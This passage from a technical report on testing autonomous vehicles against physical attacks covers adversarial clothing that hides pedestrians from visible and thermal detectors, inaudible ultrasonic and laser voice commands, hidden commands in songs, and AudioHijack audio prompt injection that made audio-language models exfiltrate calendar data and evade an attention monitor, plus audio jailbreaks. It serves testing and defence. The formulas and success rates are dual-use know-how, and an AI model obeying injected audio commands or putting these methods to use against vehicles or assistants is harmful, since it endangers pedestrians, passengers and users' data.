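| Hu and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 4.8 to 8.4 m | not reported | not reported | none |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues | YOLOv9 | 3 to 10 m | all round | 8 | random squares |

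The optimised coat's success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres. A car approaching at 50 km/h would probably detect the wearer in time to stop, but might then lose them at close range. Whether the car keeps braking depends on the tracker. At 20 km/h, a hard stop takes about 2 metres and a gentle one about 5, so the coat matters most in car parks, at crossings and when a robotaxi pulls away from the kerb. Tests should include a start from standstill with the wearer a few metres ahead.

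None of these tests used a camera on a moving car. A camera with a narrower field of view makes the same person larger in the image, so a result at 8 metres in one study may correspond to 4 or 15 metres with another camera. Testers should record the pedestrian's height in pixels along with the distance.

### Does a second camera solve the problem?

Several attacks target both visible-light and thermal cameras. A car with both would probably detect a pedestrian who had hidden from only one of them, because a thermal camera misses ink that a visible-light camera records, and insulation hidden inside a coat doesn't change the coat's colour.

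Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, relied on shape, because both cameras can see the outline of a patch. Their software adjusted the outline and gave more weight to whichever camera's detector was harder to fool. They reported success rates of 73.33% on YOLOv3 and 69.17% on Faster R-CNN. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) instead uses a printed poster with a cold patch on the back and optimises the two layers separately.

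Kim, Yu and Ro (2023) applied a multispectral coating to printed fabric. The coating is a film that lets most visible light through but has a low emissivity, so the visible camera records the print and the thermal camera records a pattern of cooler areas. The film blocks about 30% of the visible light, which weakens the print.

In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided this loss by placing the two materials side by side. Each spot on the shirt and trousers is either printed fabric, whose colour the software can choose, or aluminium film, whose colour and emissivity are fixed. The software has to choose the materials and colours together, because switching a spot to film removes the choice of colour. At each step, it adjusted the colours on a random part of the clothing, keeping the material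 there fixed, and adjusted the material everywhere else.

Five volunteers took part in the physical test, in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The team filmed them with a phone and a thermal camera and used 5,220 pairs of images. The targets included three ways of combining the cameras and two detectors that each used a single camera. The table shows how often each one missed the person:

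| What the detector uses | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Patch by Wei and colleagues | Optimised clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both images, merged at the start | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Both images, merged inside the network | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Detections from both images, merged at the end | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible image only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
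| Thermal image only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern, made of the same materials, was no better than ordinary clothes, so the optimisation produced nearly all of the effect. The effect averaged 71.0% across the five detectors, down from 99.6% in the digital test.

The clothing fooled the combined detectors, which means two cameras are not enough to stop a pedestrian from hiding. It fooled the three combined detectors more often than the two single-camera ones, but this doesn't show that combining cameras makes detection worse, because the single-camera detectors used a different model, which also missed fewer people in ordinary clothes.

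A car could also brake whenever either single-camera detector finds a person. The attack would then have to fool both at once, and the study's separate rates of 61.2% and 64.4% aren't enough to calculate how often it did. Both detectors failed in between about 26% of image pairs, if their misses overlapped as little as possible, and 61%, if they overlapped as much as possible. If the misses were unrelated, the figure would be 39%. A tester should record the joint failures directly. Braking on either detection would also cause more false alarms, because a mistake by one detector would be enough to stop the car.

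The patch by Wei and colleagues succeeded in only 21% to 33% of images here, compared with about 70% in their own study. Both figures can be right, because they had optimised a flat patch for a narrow range of angles, while the retest covered all angles and longer distances. The side view is essential for a car because a pedestrian crossing the road is side-on to it. A patch that works only within 30° of the front might hide someone walking towards the car, but that is little evidence that it would hide someone crossing.

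How well such clothing transfers depends on the detector. In digital tests, patterns designed on any one of the three combined detectors fooled YOLOv11, the single-camera model in the table, in at most 1.0% of images, but fooled Deformable DETR, another single-camera model, in 48.6% to 91.8%. A pattern designed on the combined detectors and YOLOv11 fooled YOLOv11 in 96.2% of images and Deformable DETR, which was not used in the design, in 99.0%. As with the insulated coat, designing on several detectors solves much of the transfer problem.

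A combined detector can also fail if its two images don't line up. Zhu, Ming and colleagues designed an attack called CamoShift that adds a camouflaged patch to an object and moves the object in the thermal image only. The object then appears in a different place in each image. The shift is small, at most 12 pixels for small objects.

The team produced this shift by editing the stored thermal image, not with a physical patch. Its software removed the object, filled the gap and pasted the object back in a different place. The researchers say that the shift represents differences in exposure time or frame rate between two cameras in a moving scene, which can occur without an attacker. If a car turns at 20° per second and its cameras take pictures a thirtieth of a second apart, the scene moves by about 9 pixels between the images (at a focal length of 765 pixels). A tester can check for this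 by driving past pedestrians while turning, or by shifting one of two recorded images a few pixels at a time. An attacker might cause the same mismatch by covering one of the cameras with a light-bending film like the one in the Perspective-Shift attack.

### Who would want a car to miss them?

Heat-masking clothing mainly endangers its wearer, so someone who wears it is most plausibly hiding from something other than a car, such as a security camera or drone that uses thermal imaging. They will still be wearing it when they cross the road. How common such clothing becomes would then depend on how people feel about surveillance.

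A fraudster might want a slow collision to claim compensation, but stepping out from behind a parked van is easier. A thief could try to approach a robotaxi without triggering its sensors. The worst case would be a person who gives or sells the clothing to others without telling them what it does. The coat by Zhu, Huang and colleagues looks ordinary, so its wearer might never find out. These cases are hypothetical, and none of the studies above documents an attack outside research.

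Hiding a pedestrian from the detector is of little use to an attacker who wants to harm the car's passengers. Such an attacker could instead place a heated dummy at the roadside, which might make the car brake suddenly and would need no optimisation. Studies of hiding attacks don't measure this appearing attack, so it needs a separate test.

### Winter coats and warm evenings

Many people wear insulation for ordinary reasons, and a quilted jacket, rucksack or reflective vest breaks up their heat image in a pattern that nobody has optimised. The closest evidence on the effect of such items comes from the control groups. Insulating squares in random places made YOLOv9 miss the person in about a quarter of the frames, three times as many as with ordinary clothing, but random areas of aluminium film had no measurable effect in the visible-thermal study. The two studies used different materials,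 detectors and confidence thresholds, so neither gives a miss rate for these everyday items.

Fully insulated clothing might interfere with detection less than patches of insulation do. Zhu, Huang and colleagues report that it had only a weak effect in their 2022 study, possibly because an evenly cool body still has the outline of a person, with a warm face and hands. But in their 2026 digital tests, the effect didn't fall sharply as the insulated area grew. Squares with four times the best area still hid the model in 78.12% of images, compared with 86.38% at the best size. These layouts were optimised, so the results can't predict how an ordinary winter coat will affect detection, but they are a reason to test one.

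Training data may make the problem worse. FLIR recorded the older set of street images in and around Santa Barbara, California, from November to May. Winters there are mild, so the set probably contains few people in heavy coats and hats. A detector can score 0.95 in average precision on such images, as YOLOv9 did, and still miss pedestrians dressed for a colder winter, such as Oslo's.

Hot weather can also hide pedestrians from a thermal camera. If the air and the road are at 33 °C, the earlier formula gives 33 °C for the outer surface of the clothing, whatever its insulation, so the pedestrian has almost no contrast with the background. Rain can have a similar effect by cooling clothes and road to nearly the same temperature.

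A carmaker can test all of this without designing an adversarial pattern. The test needs people of different sizes in summer clothes, thick coats, rainwear, reflective vests and foil emergency blankets, with and without rucksacks, in the climates where the car will be sold. They should walk across the car's path, towards the car and away from it. The tester should measure the clothing's surface temperature with a contact thermometer, because a thermal camera misreads foil, and record the air temperature, road temperature and cloud cover. Clothes that have just been put on should be given time to warm up, since a coat straight from a cold car boot looks colder to the camera than it will after ten minutes of wear.

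## Testing voice assistants in cars

An attacker can give a car's voice assistant a false command in three ways, each exploiting a different weakness. The first is to play a recorded or cloned voice, which the speech recogniser transcribes correctly, but the car doesn't check who is speaking. The second is to optimise a sound so that people hear a song while the recogniser outputs a command. This is an adversarial example in the same sense as a patch on a traffic sign. The third is to aim ultrasound or laser light at the microphone, which converts it into the electrical signal that speech would have produced. A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the others, although news reports often call them all "hidden commands". For instance, retraining the recogniser can't stop a clear recording of a real command.

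### Recorded and cloned voices

An attacker needs no knowledge of any model to carry out a replay attack. *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020), a survey, describes researchers who played recorded commands to a phone's assistant from loudspeakers about 30 centimetres away. In a car, the sound could come from a passenger's phone, a video or a voice message.

Some assistants are designed to respond only to their owner's voice, but the check can be weak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, trained Apple's Siri on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could also wake it. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, found that Apple's and Google's phones checked the voice only during the wake word, so a different person could speak the rest of the command. On each of the four phones and tablets they tested, at least one of 18 ready-made synthetic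 voices passed as the owner's. Voice cloning has since made imitation easier. *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that synthetic voice clones made iPhones and laptops carry out unintended actions. Carmakers can't simply tighten the check, because passengers are also meant to use voice commands, for example to open their windows.

People in the car will hear a replayed command, so this attack matters most when the car is empty or nobody is paying attention. It is still the right place to start a test, because if the car doesn't obey a plain recording played from the passenger seat, testers can't tell whether the disguise is why a disguised command fails from the same seat.

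### Sounds that people and recognisers hear differently

To disguise a command as music, the attacker's software starts with a song x and searches for a small change δ that does the following:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) + α‖δ‖²

Here f is the speech recogniser and t is the phrase the attacker wants it to output. L measures how far the output is from that phrase, ‖δ‖² is the energy of the change, and α sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the change quiet. The formula resembles the one for stickers on stop signs, with a phrase in place of a label. A phrase is harder to produce than a label because the recogniser has to output every word in the right order.

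In 2018 Carlini and Wagner used this approach against DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. They could alter any recording so that DeepSpeech transcribed it as a command of their choice, according to *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). But they fed the sound to the recogniser as a file, and *CommanderSong* reports that the method does not work over the air. Altered audio played aloud has to work despite noise and distortion from the loudspeaker and echoes from the room.

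Yuan and colleagues therefore added random noise to the song at each step of their search, for the same reason that sticker designers average over many views. Their target was Kaldi, another open-source recogniser, whose workings they knew. They played the songs in a meeting room, recorded them with a phone 1.5 metres away and passed the recording to Kaldi. The table shows the share of words that Kaldi transcribed as intended:

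| Loudspeaker | Command to make a credit card payment | Command to call a number |
|---|---|---|
| Portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| Laptop | 82% | 60% |
| Public-address speaker | 72% | 70% |

These rates are per word, but a car acts on whole commands. The payment command has ten words. If Kaldi had an independent 90% chance of getting each word right, it would get all ten right in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). Errors often cluster in practice, so the true rate could be higher, but it can't be calculated from the table. Some commands also work even if a word is wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that a phone number has to be completely right, while "airplane" may be enough to switch on airplane mode.

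The noise that made the songs robust also made the changes easier to notice. In the songs that Yuan's team fed to Kaldi as files, the ratio of the song's power to the change's power was between 14 and 18.6 decibels, so the change had 1% to 4% of the song's power. In the songs for loudspeakers, the ratio was below 2 decibels, and the change had about 70% of the song's power. The team played both kinds to 204 people. Depending on the type of music, 15% to 28% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs made for files, compared with about 65% in the songs made for loudspeakers. Many blamed the loudspeaker and nobody identified the command, so passengers might think that the radio had poor reception.

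Most of the songs did not work reliably on other speech recognition systems. Songs that carried "open the door" or "good night" also worked on two products by the Chinese company iFLYTEK, but a song with "airplane mode on" scored 66% on one and 0% on the other. DeepSpeech transcribed none of the commands correctly.

Schönherr and colleagues (2019) later made the changes harder to hear by placing them where louder parts of the recording mask them, a technique known as psychoacoustic hiding. Simple filtering can remove such changes, because a recogniser doesn't need sounds that people can't hear. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) moved from open-source recognisers to physical attacks on commercial devices whose workings the attackers did not know.

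The most relevant experiment for cars is a small one by Yuan and colleagues, who hid the command "open the door" in a song and broadcast it over a simulated radio station. When a radio played the song near several phones, iFLYTEK's app always transcribed the command. Unlike those phones, a car can subtract the sound of its own loudspeakers from the microphone signal. Many assistants also turn the music down when they detect the wake word, which might make the rest of a hidden command too quiet to recognize. Playing the song from a passenger's phone avoids both obstacles, so a test should include both the car's loudspeakers and a phone.

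### How ultrasound turns into speech inside a microphone

People can't hear sound above about 20 kilohertz (20,000 vibrations per second), and voice assistants don't need it, so the recording electronics filter it out. An attacker can still get a command past the filter because the microphone distorts the sound before it reaches the filter.

Let m(t) be the command as an ordinary sound wave. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and transmits

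s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(ωt)

where ω sets the pitch of the carrier. Every frequency in this signal is above the range of hearing if the carrier is high enough. An ideal microphone would output a copy of s, and the filter would remove it. A real microphone outputs approximately A·s + B·s², where B is small. Since cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½cos(2ωt), the squared part is

s² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)² cos(2ωt)

The second term lies at twice the carrier's frequency, and the filter removes it. The first term contains no carrier at all:

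½(1 + m)² = ½ + m + ½m²

The ½ term is a constant, which the electronics block. The m term is the command at its original audible pitch, and it passes through the filter like any other speech. The ½m² term is distortion. If the command is a single tone half as strong as the carrier, the distortion at double its pitch is an eighth as strong as the recovered tone, too weak to hide it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect on two common types of microphone: they sent a single tone on an ultrasonic carrier and found the tone in the output.

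The same equation explains why the attack has a short range. Because the microphone squares the signal, halving the strength of the ultrasound reduces the recovered command to a quarter. Moving the loudspeaker from 10 centimetres to 1 metre away would make an ordinary voice 10 times weaker at the microphone, but it makes the recovered command 100 times weaker. Air also absorbs ultrasound. More power helps only up to a point, because loudspeakers also distort the signal, and at high power this distortion starts to make the command audible.

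### What DolphinAttack did to an Audi

Zhang and colleagues tested inaudible voice commands on 16 types of device, including phones, an Amazon Echo and the navigation system of an Audi Q3, covering seven speech recognition systems. Nearly all the devices accepted commands. The commands worked from up to 1.75 metres away on an iPhone 4s and 1.65 metres on the Echo, but only 10 centimetres on the Audi. Someone also had to switch on the Audi's voice control by hand first. The team gave the Audi its command in Chinese because the system did not support English.

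The Audi test by Zhang and colleagues shows that the microphone in a production car can convert ultrasound into a command that the car accepts. The loudspeaker was 10 centimetres from the microphone, and an attacker that close is already inside the car and could type in a new destination. The test doesn't show that the attack would work from the next lane. Zhang and colleagues report neither the noise level nor the car's speed during the test.

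They did measure the effect of noise on an Apple Watch by playing recorded background sounds:

| Simulated place | Noise level | Wake word recognised | "Turn on airplane mode" recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55–65 dB | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 65–75 dB | 100% | 80% |
| Street | 75–85 dB | 90% | 30% |

A car at motorway speed is typically about as loud as the café. Noise affected the longer command more because a single misheard word was enough to make it fail. In a noisy cabin, an attack may therefore wake the assistant much more often than it gets a command carried out, so a tester should count wake-ups and completed commands separately.

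The hardware mattered at least as much as the software. An iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake word, from 2 centimetres away, and rejected the commands, while other phones with Siri accepted them from further away. A result for one car may therefore not hold for another that uses the same assistant with a different microphone, or for the same model after the carmaker changes microphone supplier.

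Other researchers achieved longer ranges, but not with cars. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, attacked an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres. According to Sugawara and colleagues, the longest range at the time of their study was 7.6 metres in open space, achieved by a system that divided the signal among 61 loudspeakers. They add that windows shorten the range. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a scenario in which one car sends inaudible commands to the voice-controlled driver assistance of a van close in front. Given these ranges, the vehicles would have to be bumper to bumper, and the signal would have to pass through closed windows. This evidence is consistent with the low feasibility rating for an inaudible command from outside in the earlier risk table.

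### Laser light and linked accounts

Microphones can also respond to light. Sugawara and colleagues varied a laser's brightness to match a recorded command and aimed it at the small opening above a microphone, which produced the same kind of signal as it does for sound. The laser worked on some smart speakers from 110 metres away, the length of the longest corridor available. The team also controlled a speaker on a windowsill from a tower 75 metres away, through closed double glazing.

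Glass helps protect a car against ultrasound but would do little to stop a laser. The attacker needs a clear line to the microphone's opening. In many cars the microphones are in the ceiling and point downwards, so that line is hard to find from outside, and keeping the beam on such a small target would be even harder while the car moves. The study tested smart speakers, cameras, a thermostat, phones and tablets, but no car microphones. A tester could find out whether a laser could reach a parked car's microphones by checking whether any of their openings are visible through the windows.

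The study's results for Tesla and Ford concern a different route, in which owners link a car to an online account so that a voice assistant at home can operate it. The researchers linked a Tesla Model S to Google Assistant through a third-party app. They could then locate the car, lock and unlock its doors and boot, and control its charging and climate system by voice alone, without a PIN or a key nearby. They could not start it without the key nearby.

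Ford's own link to Google Assistant required a PIN to unlock the doors or start the engine, but did not limit wrong guesses. The team unlocked the car and started its engine remotely. When they shifted out of "park", the engine stopped, so a thief could have got into the car but not driven it away. An attacker would only have to come within sight of the smart speaker in the owner's living room, not near the car. Both companies learned of the findings before publication in 2019 and may have changed their systems since.

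The tester should link the car to every home assistant it supports and try each command from there, with the car parked and the key far away. A test of the cabin microphones would miss commands sent this way. Repeated wrong PINs should lock the function until the owner confirms in some other way.

### What speech can control in 2026

Carmakers began to add large language models to their assistants in 2023, when Mercedes-Benz started a trial of ChatGPT in American cars. Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its assistant in 2024 and said at launch that ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. Tesla introduced Grok, a chatbot from xAI, in 2025. Tesla said that Grok could not yet issue commands to the car, but later let Grok set navigation destinations.

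The functions that voice commands can control differ between models and countries, and can change with a software update. A brochure that advertises an "AI assistant" doesn't show which functions these are. The tester should compile a list by trying each function by voice from each seat, with the car parked and moving, and noting whether the car carries out the command, rejects it or asks for confirmation. The tester should check the list again after every major update.

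The design of the assistant also affects which attacks apply. If the language model receives text from a speech recogniser, an attack like CommanderSong still has to fool the recogniser, but the language model may recover the command from a garbled transcript that an older assistant would have rejected. In newer designs, an audio-language model processes the sound directly and responds in text, speech or actions, so there may be no transcript for the car to check or for an investigator to read afterwards.

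### Attacks on audio-language models

Several recent studies attack such models, but they assume different attackers. Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, added subtle changes to harmless recordings, such as a question about the weather, to make models produce harmful content. Yu, Jin and colleagues, in *Now You Hear Me*, embedded forbidden requests in a spoken story. Both are jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own safety rules. In a car, the person most likely to try one is a passenger who wants something the assistant refuses. A carmaker can limit the damage by enforcing the important rules in a separate component, which could, for example, keep the doors closed above walking pace even if the model has agreed to open them.

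A third party who wants to control somebody else's assistant has a harder task, because they don't know what the user will say. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for this case, called AudioHijack. It alters a recording that the user gives to the assistant, such as a song to identify or a meeting to transcribe, so that the assistant carries out the attacker's order instead. The CHAI signs hijack a driving model in a similar way, but through written words. IEEE Spectrum's 2026 report on hijacked voice AI is based on the AudioHijack research.

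The search minimises

E[ L(M(x̂, c), r) ] + α‖x̂ − x∗h‖ + β·max(κ − W, 0)

- **E[ … ]** averages over many possible user instructions c. M is the audio-language model, x̂ is the altered recording, r is the response that the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model's response is from it.
- **x∗h** is the original recording x with the echo h of a real room. The second term keeps the altered recording close to this version, so that the changes sound like an echo rather than noise.
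- **W** is the share of the model's attention that goes to the recording. Attention weights determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next word of the response. If W is below the minimum κ, the third term adds a penalty.

Averaging over many instructions made the recordings more effective with new ones. Against one model, recordings designed for a single pair of instructions succeeded in 18% to 65% of attempts with new instructions, depending on the attacker's aim, while those designed for many instructions succeeded in more than 77%.

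Chen's team attacked 13 open-weight models. Average success rates for the different aims were between 79% and 96% per attempt, measured with instructions that the search had not used. The recordings made the three models that could use software tools search the web, download files and email the user's calendar entries to a stranger. One of them, Voxtral-Mini, often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email, and the success rate for that task fell to 59%. The study did not test whether the same method would work on a car's windows or door locks, but this is reasonable to test because a model would control them as tools too.

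Chen and colleagues attacked three commercial models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral and triggered unauthorised use of tools in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. They used only recordings that had already worked on models they ran themselves, so these figures measure only how often successful attacks carried over to the commercial services. Two of the three services ran versions of open models that the team had attacked directly, and the third shared its audio-processing part with one of them. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between different families of models remains insufficient. A carmaker that builds its assistant on an open model is therefore more exposed than one whose model is unrelated to any public model.

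The team also sent its recordings to the models as files rather than playing them aloud into a microphone. A car's cabin adds its own echo, and the study does not show whether this would destroy an attack made of artificial echo. The most direct risk is to an assistant that receives audio as data, for instance to summarise a voice message or podcast. On one model, changing only 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip was enough in 58% of attempts, and changing 30 seconds was enough in 89%. A tester should ask the carmaker whether any audio from the internet or a phone goes straight to the model.

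AudioHijack's recordings are ordinary audible sound, although CyberInsider's headline, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, might suggest ultrasound. A filter for ultrasound would therefore have no effect on them. Whether people notice the changes is less certain than the study's title suggests, because Chen's team compared recordings with software measures and did not ask any listeners. The team also measured the changes against a version of the recording that already had an echo, so the reported ratio of about 29 decibels does not count the echo as a change.

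Warning the model about injected commands, with examples, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most aims. A similar warning worked much better against written notes in the robot arm study. When the model checked its own responses for signs of an attack, it detected 28% of attacks. A detector that monitored the attention weights caught 93%, but only 69% after the team redesigned its attack to draw less attention.

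### How few of these tests involved a cabin

The Audi is the only car in these studies whose own microphone received the attack.

| Study | Target | Distance | Place | Noise | Microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi, through a phone | 1.5 m | Meeting room | Not reported | One phone |
| Zhang and colleagues | Audi Q3 navigation | 0.1 m | In the car | Not reported | Not reported |
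| Sugawara and colleagues | Smart speakers, phones and others | Up to 110 m | Corridors and offices | Office level | Several, with the laser on one |
| Chen and colleagues | Audio-language models | None, sent as files | None | None | None |

None of the four papers reports a test with road noise and several cabin microphones. Road noise could weaken an attack by masking part of the signal, and several microphones could weaken it by letting the car compare their signals and work out which seat a voice comes from. But the cabin is small, so a phone in a passenger's hand is closer to the microphones than the loudspeaker was to the phone in Yuan's meeting room, which could strengthen the attack. Only a test in the car can show whether the shorter distance outweighs the noise and the extra microphones.

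These conditions matter most in such a test:

| Condition | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Source | The car's loudspeakers, a phone on each seat, a loudspeaker outside |
| Windows | Closed, slightly open, fully open |
| Noise | Parked, town speed, motorway speed, fan on high, rain, conversation |
| Activation | Wake word, button, and shortly after a real command while the assistant is still listening |
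| Command | Short and long, with and without a confirmation |
| Language | Every language that the assistant accepts |
| Control | The unaltered song, and a plain recording of the command at the same loudness |

The third way of activating the assistant is to speak just after it responds. Many assistants keep listening for a few seconds so that the passenger can add something, and during this time an attack doesn't need a wake word.

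For each attempt, the tester should record whether the assistant woke, what it transcribed, which action it chose and whether the car carried it out. Suppose a tester plays an altered song 50 times at motorway speed. The assistant wakes 20 times, transcribes the whole command 8 times and opens the window 5 times, so the model-level success rate is 16% and the system-level rate is 10%. If the unaltered song also wakes the assistant in 3 of 50 plays, some of the 20 activations were ordinary false activations.

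A 10% success rate per command can understate the risk, because a song can contain the command more than once. With ten repetitions, each with an independent 10% chance, the window would open at least once in 65% of plays (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A broadcast also reaches many cars. If 100,000 cars are tuned in and the command works in 1% of them, it works in a thousand cars. A success rate that is acceptable for an attack that needs a person in the passenger seat may therefore be far too high for one that works over the radio.

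### Which commands to test first

Voice commands should be tested in order of the harm that a false command could do, starting with the most harmful. But most of the existing evidence is about commands that do little damage, and none of the studies shows that a hidden sound can steer or brake a car.

| Command | Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Media and volume | Distraction, or a fright from sudden loud music | Zhang and colleagues played music on an Amazon Echo with inaudible commands. No test in a car |
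| Calls and messages | Eavesdropping, loss of private data | Inaudible commands started calls on phones. Chen and colleagues made models send emails, using sound files |
| Navigation | Wrong destination, more serious in a robotaxi | Shown on an Audi Q3 from 10 cm, after manual activation |
| Climate and charging | Discomfort, an empty battery | Sugawara and colleagues controlled both on a Tesla through a linked account |
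| Windows | Trapped fingers, theft from a parked car | No demonstration in these studies |
| Doors | Theft, or a passenger falling out if the car allows it while moving | Unlocked on a Tesla and a Ford through linked accounts, not through the cars' microphones |
| Starting the engine | Theft, exhaust fumes in a closed garage | Done on a Ford through a linked account, but the engine stopped on leaving "park". Failed on a Tesla without the key |
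| Steering, braking and speed | A crash | Only a scenario, in *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* |

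## From a fooled model to a fooled vehicle

In 2020 researchers made a car accelerate by altering a speed limit sign. Few other teams have tested their patterns on production cars. Patterns that fooled research models had no effect on most of the production cars tested.

### A strip of tape and a cruise control

The security company McAfee stuck one strip of black tape, about 5 centimetres long, on a 35 mph (56 km/h) speed limit sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla then read the limit as 85 mph (137 km/h), and the car sped up. The driver took over and braked at about 50 mph (80 km/h), according to The Register (2020).

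McAfee's researchers had started with stickers designed to fool their own webcam-based sign classifier, and these worked on the Tesla almost at once. They then removed the stickers one by one, and the car still displayed the wrong speed limit when only the tape was left. The final attack therefore needed no optimised pattern, and many people who looked at the sign did not notice the change.

The misreading affected the car's speed only because of two other features. Speed Assist determined the speed limit, and the cruise control could adopt that limit as its target when the driver double-tapped a lever. Without this link, the same tape would have changed only a number on the display. The 50 mph in the title of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* matches the difference between the actual and misread limits, but in the filmed test the driver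 braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

The affected cars were the 2016 Model S and Model X with Tesla's "hardware pack 1", which included a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. McAfee informed both companies in autumn 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cars, but Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such signs correctly. The attack failed when McAfee tried it on one 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, though the researchers called this testing very limited.

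Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's hardware in 2017, and the tape reportedly did not work on newer versions of the two models, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*. This is weak evidence that recognition had improved, because McAfee noted at the time that the newest Teslas did not seem to read traffic signs at all. The test shows that a misread sign can make a car accelerate, but not that it could do so in a car sold in 2026.

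The RP2 team only ran classifiers on cropped images, and no car responded to its stickers. ITPro's article nevertheless says the stickers set an automated car in motion at a stop sign, which also shows how easily readers can confuse a fooled model with a fooled vehicle.

### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang and colleagues found six attacks in which printed patches or posters had hidden or faked a traffic sign in the physical world. Only two had been tested on a production car, one on a Tesla and the other on an unnamed model. Wang's group therefore ran a larger test on four car models from 2023 and 2024. It did not name the models, which came from four of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. The group estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold there in 2023.

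The group chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models outdoors. It computed the patterns on YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN and put them on stop signs and 25 mph (40 km/h) speed limit signs. To check its versions, it first repeated the original tests on research models:

| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate of the new version |
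|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Poor copies are therefore an unlikely reason for the failures that followed.

On sunny afternoons, the group drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) and watched the display. An attack counted as a success if the display did not show the sign. The group tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, with three runs each. Two combinations succeeded in every run and the other 28 in none, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

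Both successes were on the same car, which the group calls C2. For one of the two successful patterns, the original paper had reported a transfer rate of less than 20%, so that pattern fooled this production car more easily than the research models. The low overall rate describes none of the cars well, because C2 missed the sign every time with those two patterns, while the other three cars displayed it every time with all of the patterns.

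Three runs are also too few to establish that an attack doesn't work. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, it fails in all three with probability (1 − p)³, which is above 5% for any p below 63%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures therefore rule out only success rates above 63%. Similarly, three successes rule out only rates below 37%.

Pooling all 84 failed runs would lower the upper bound to 3.5%, but only if the 28 combinations had the same success rate. The two combinations that always worked are a reason to doubt this.

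Finally, a missing icon is not itself a driving error, and the group did not test whether any of these cars would have driven through a stop sign.

### How a car keeps a sign in memory

While investigating why the success rate was low, Wang and colleagues discovered that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. The car still had the sign in memory, whereas an ordinary tracker would typically have dropped it in less than 3 seconds.

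They call this design spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it passes that position, however long that takes. The design makes sense because a car may stop behind a lorry that blocks its view of a sign for minutes.

Sign memorisation also changes what an attack has to achieve. To keep a sign off the display, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could memorise the sign, whereas an appearing attack needs to work only once. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half, so its success rate per frame is 50%. A hiding attack with this pattern fails because the car memorises the real sign in the first half, but an appearing attack succeeds because the car memorises the false sign in the second half.

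### Turning frame counts into success per drive

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Let t be the shortest time a car must detect a sign to memorise it. At speed v, the car covers a distance of v × t in that time, so an approach of length d contains about d / (v × t) separate chances to memorise the sign.

If fᵢ is the attack's success rate during chance i, and there are n chances, then

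SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

The first formula gives the probability that the attack works at every chance. The product in the second is the probability that it fails at every chance, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that it works at least once.

If an attack has five one-second chances in a drive and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack works in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of drives, because it must succeed at all five. An appearing attack needs only one success, so it works in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%. Counting frames would give 50% for both. When the two kinds of attack have the same rate at each chance, hiding is never easier than appearing, because SysHA can't exceed the lowest of those rates and SysAA can't be less than the highest.

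Real attacks have different success rates at different distances. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed full-size stop signs from the driver's side of the road and ran detectors on the videos. YOLO v2 missed these shares of the frames:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Sign with RP2 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
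| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |

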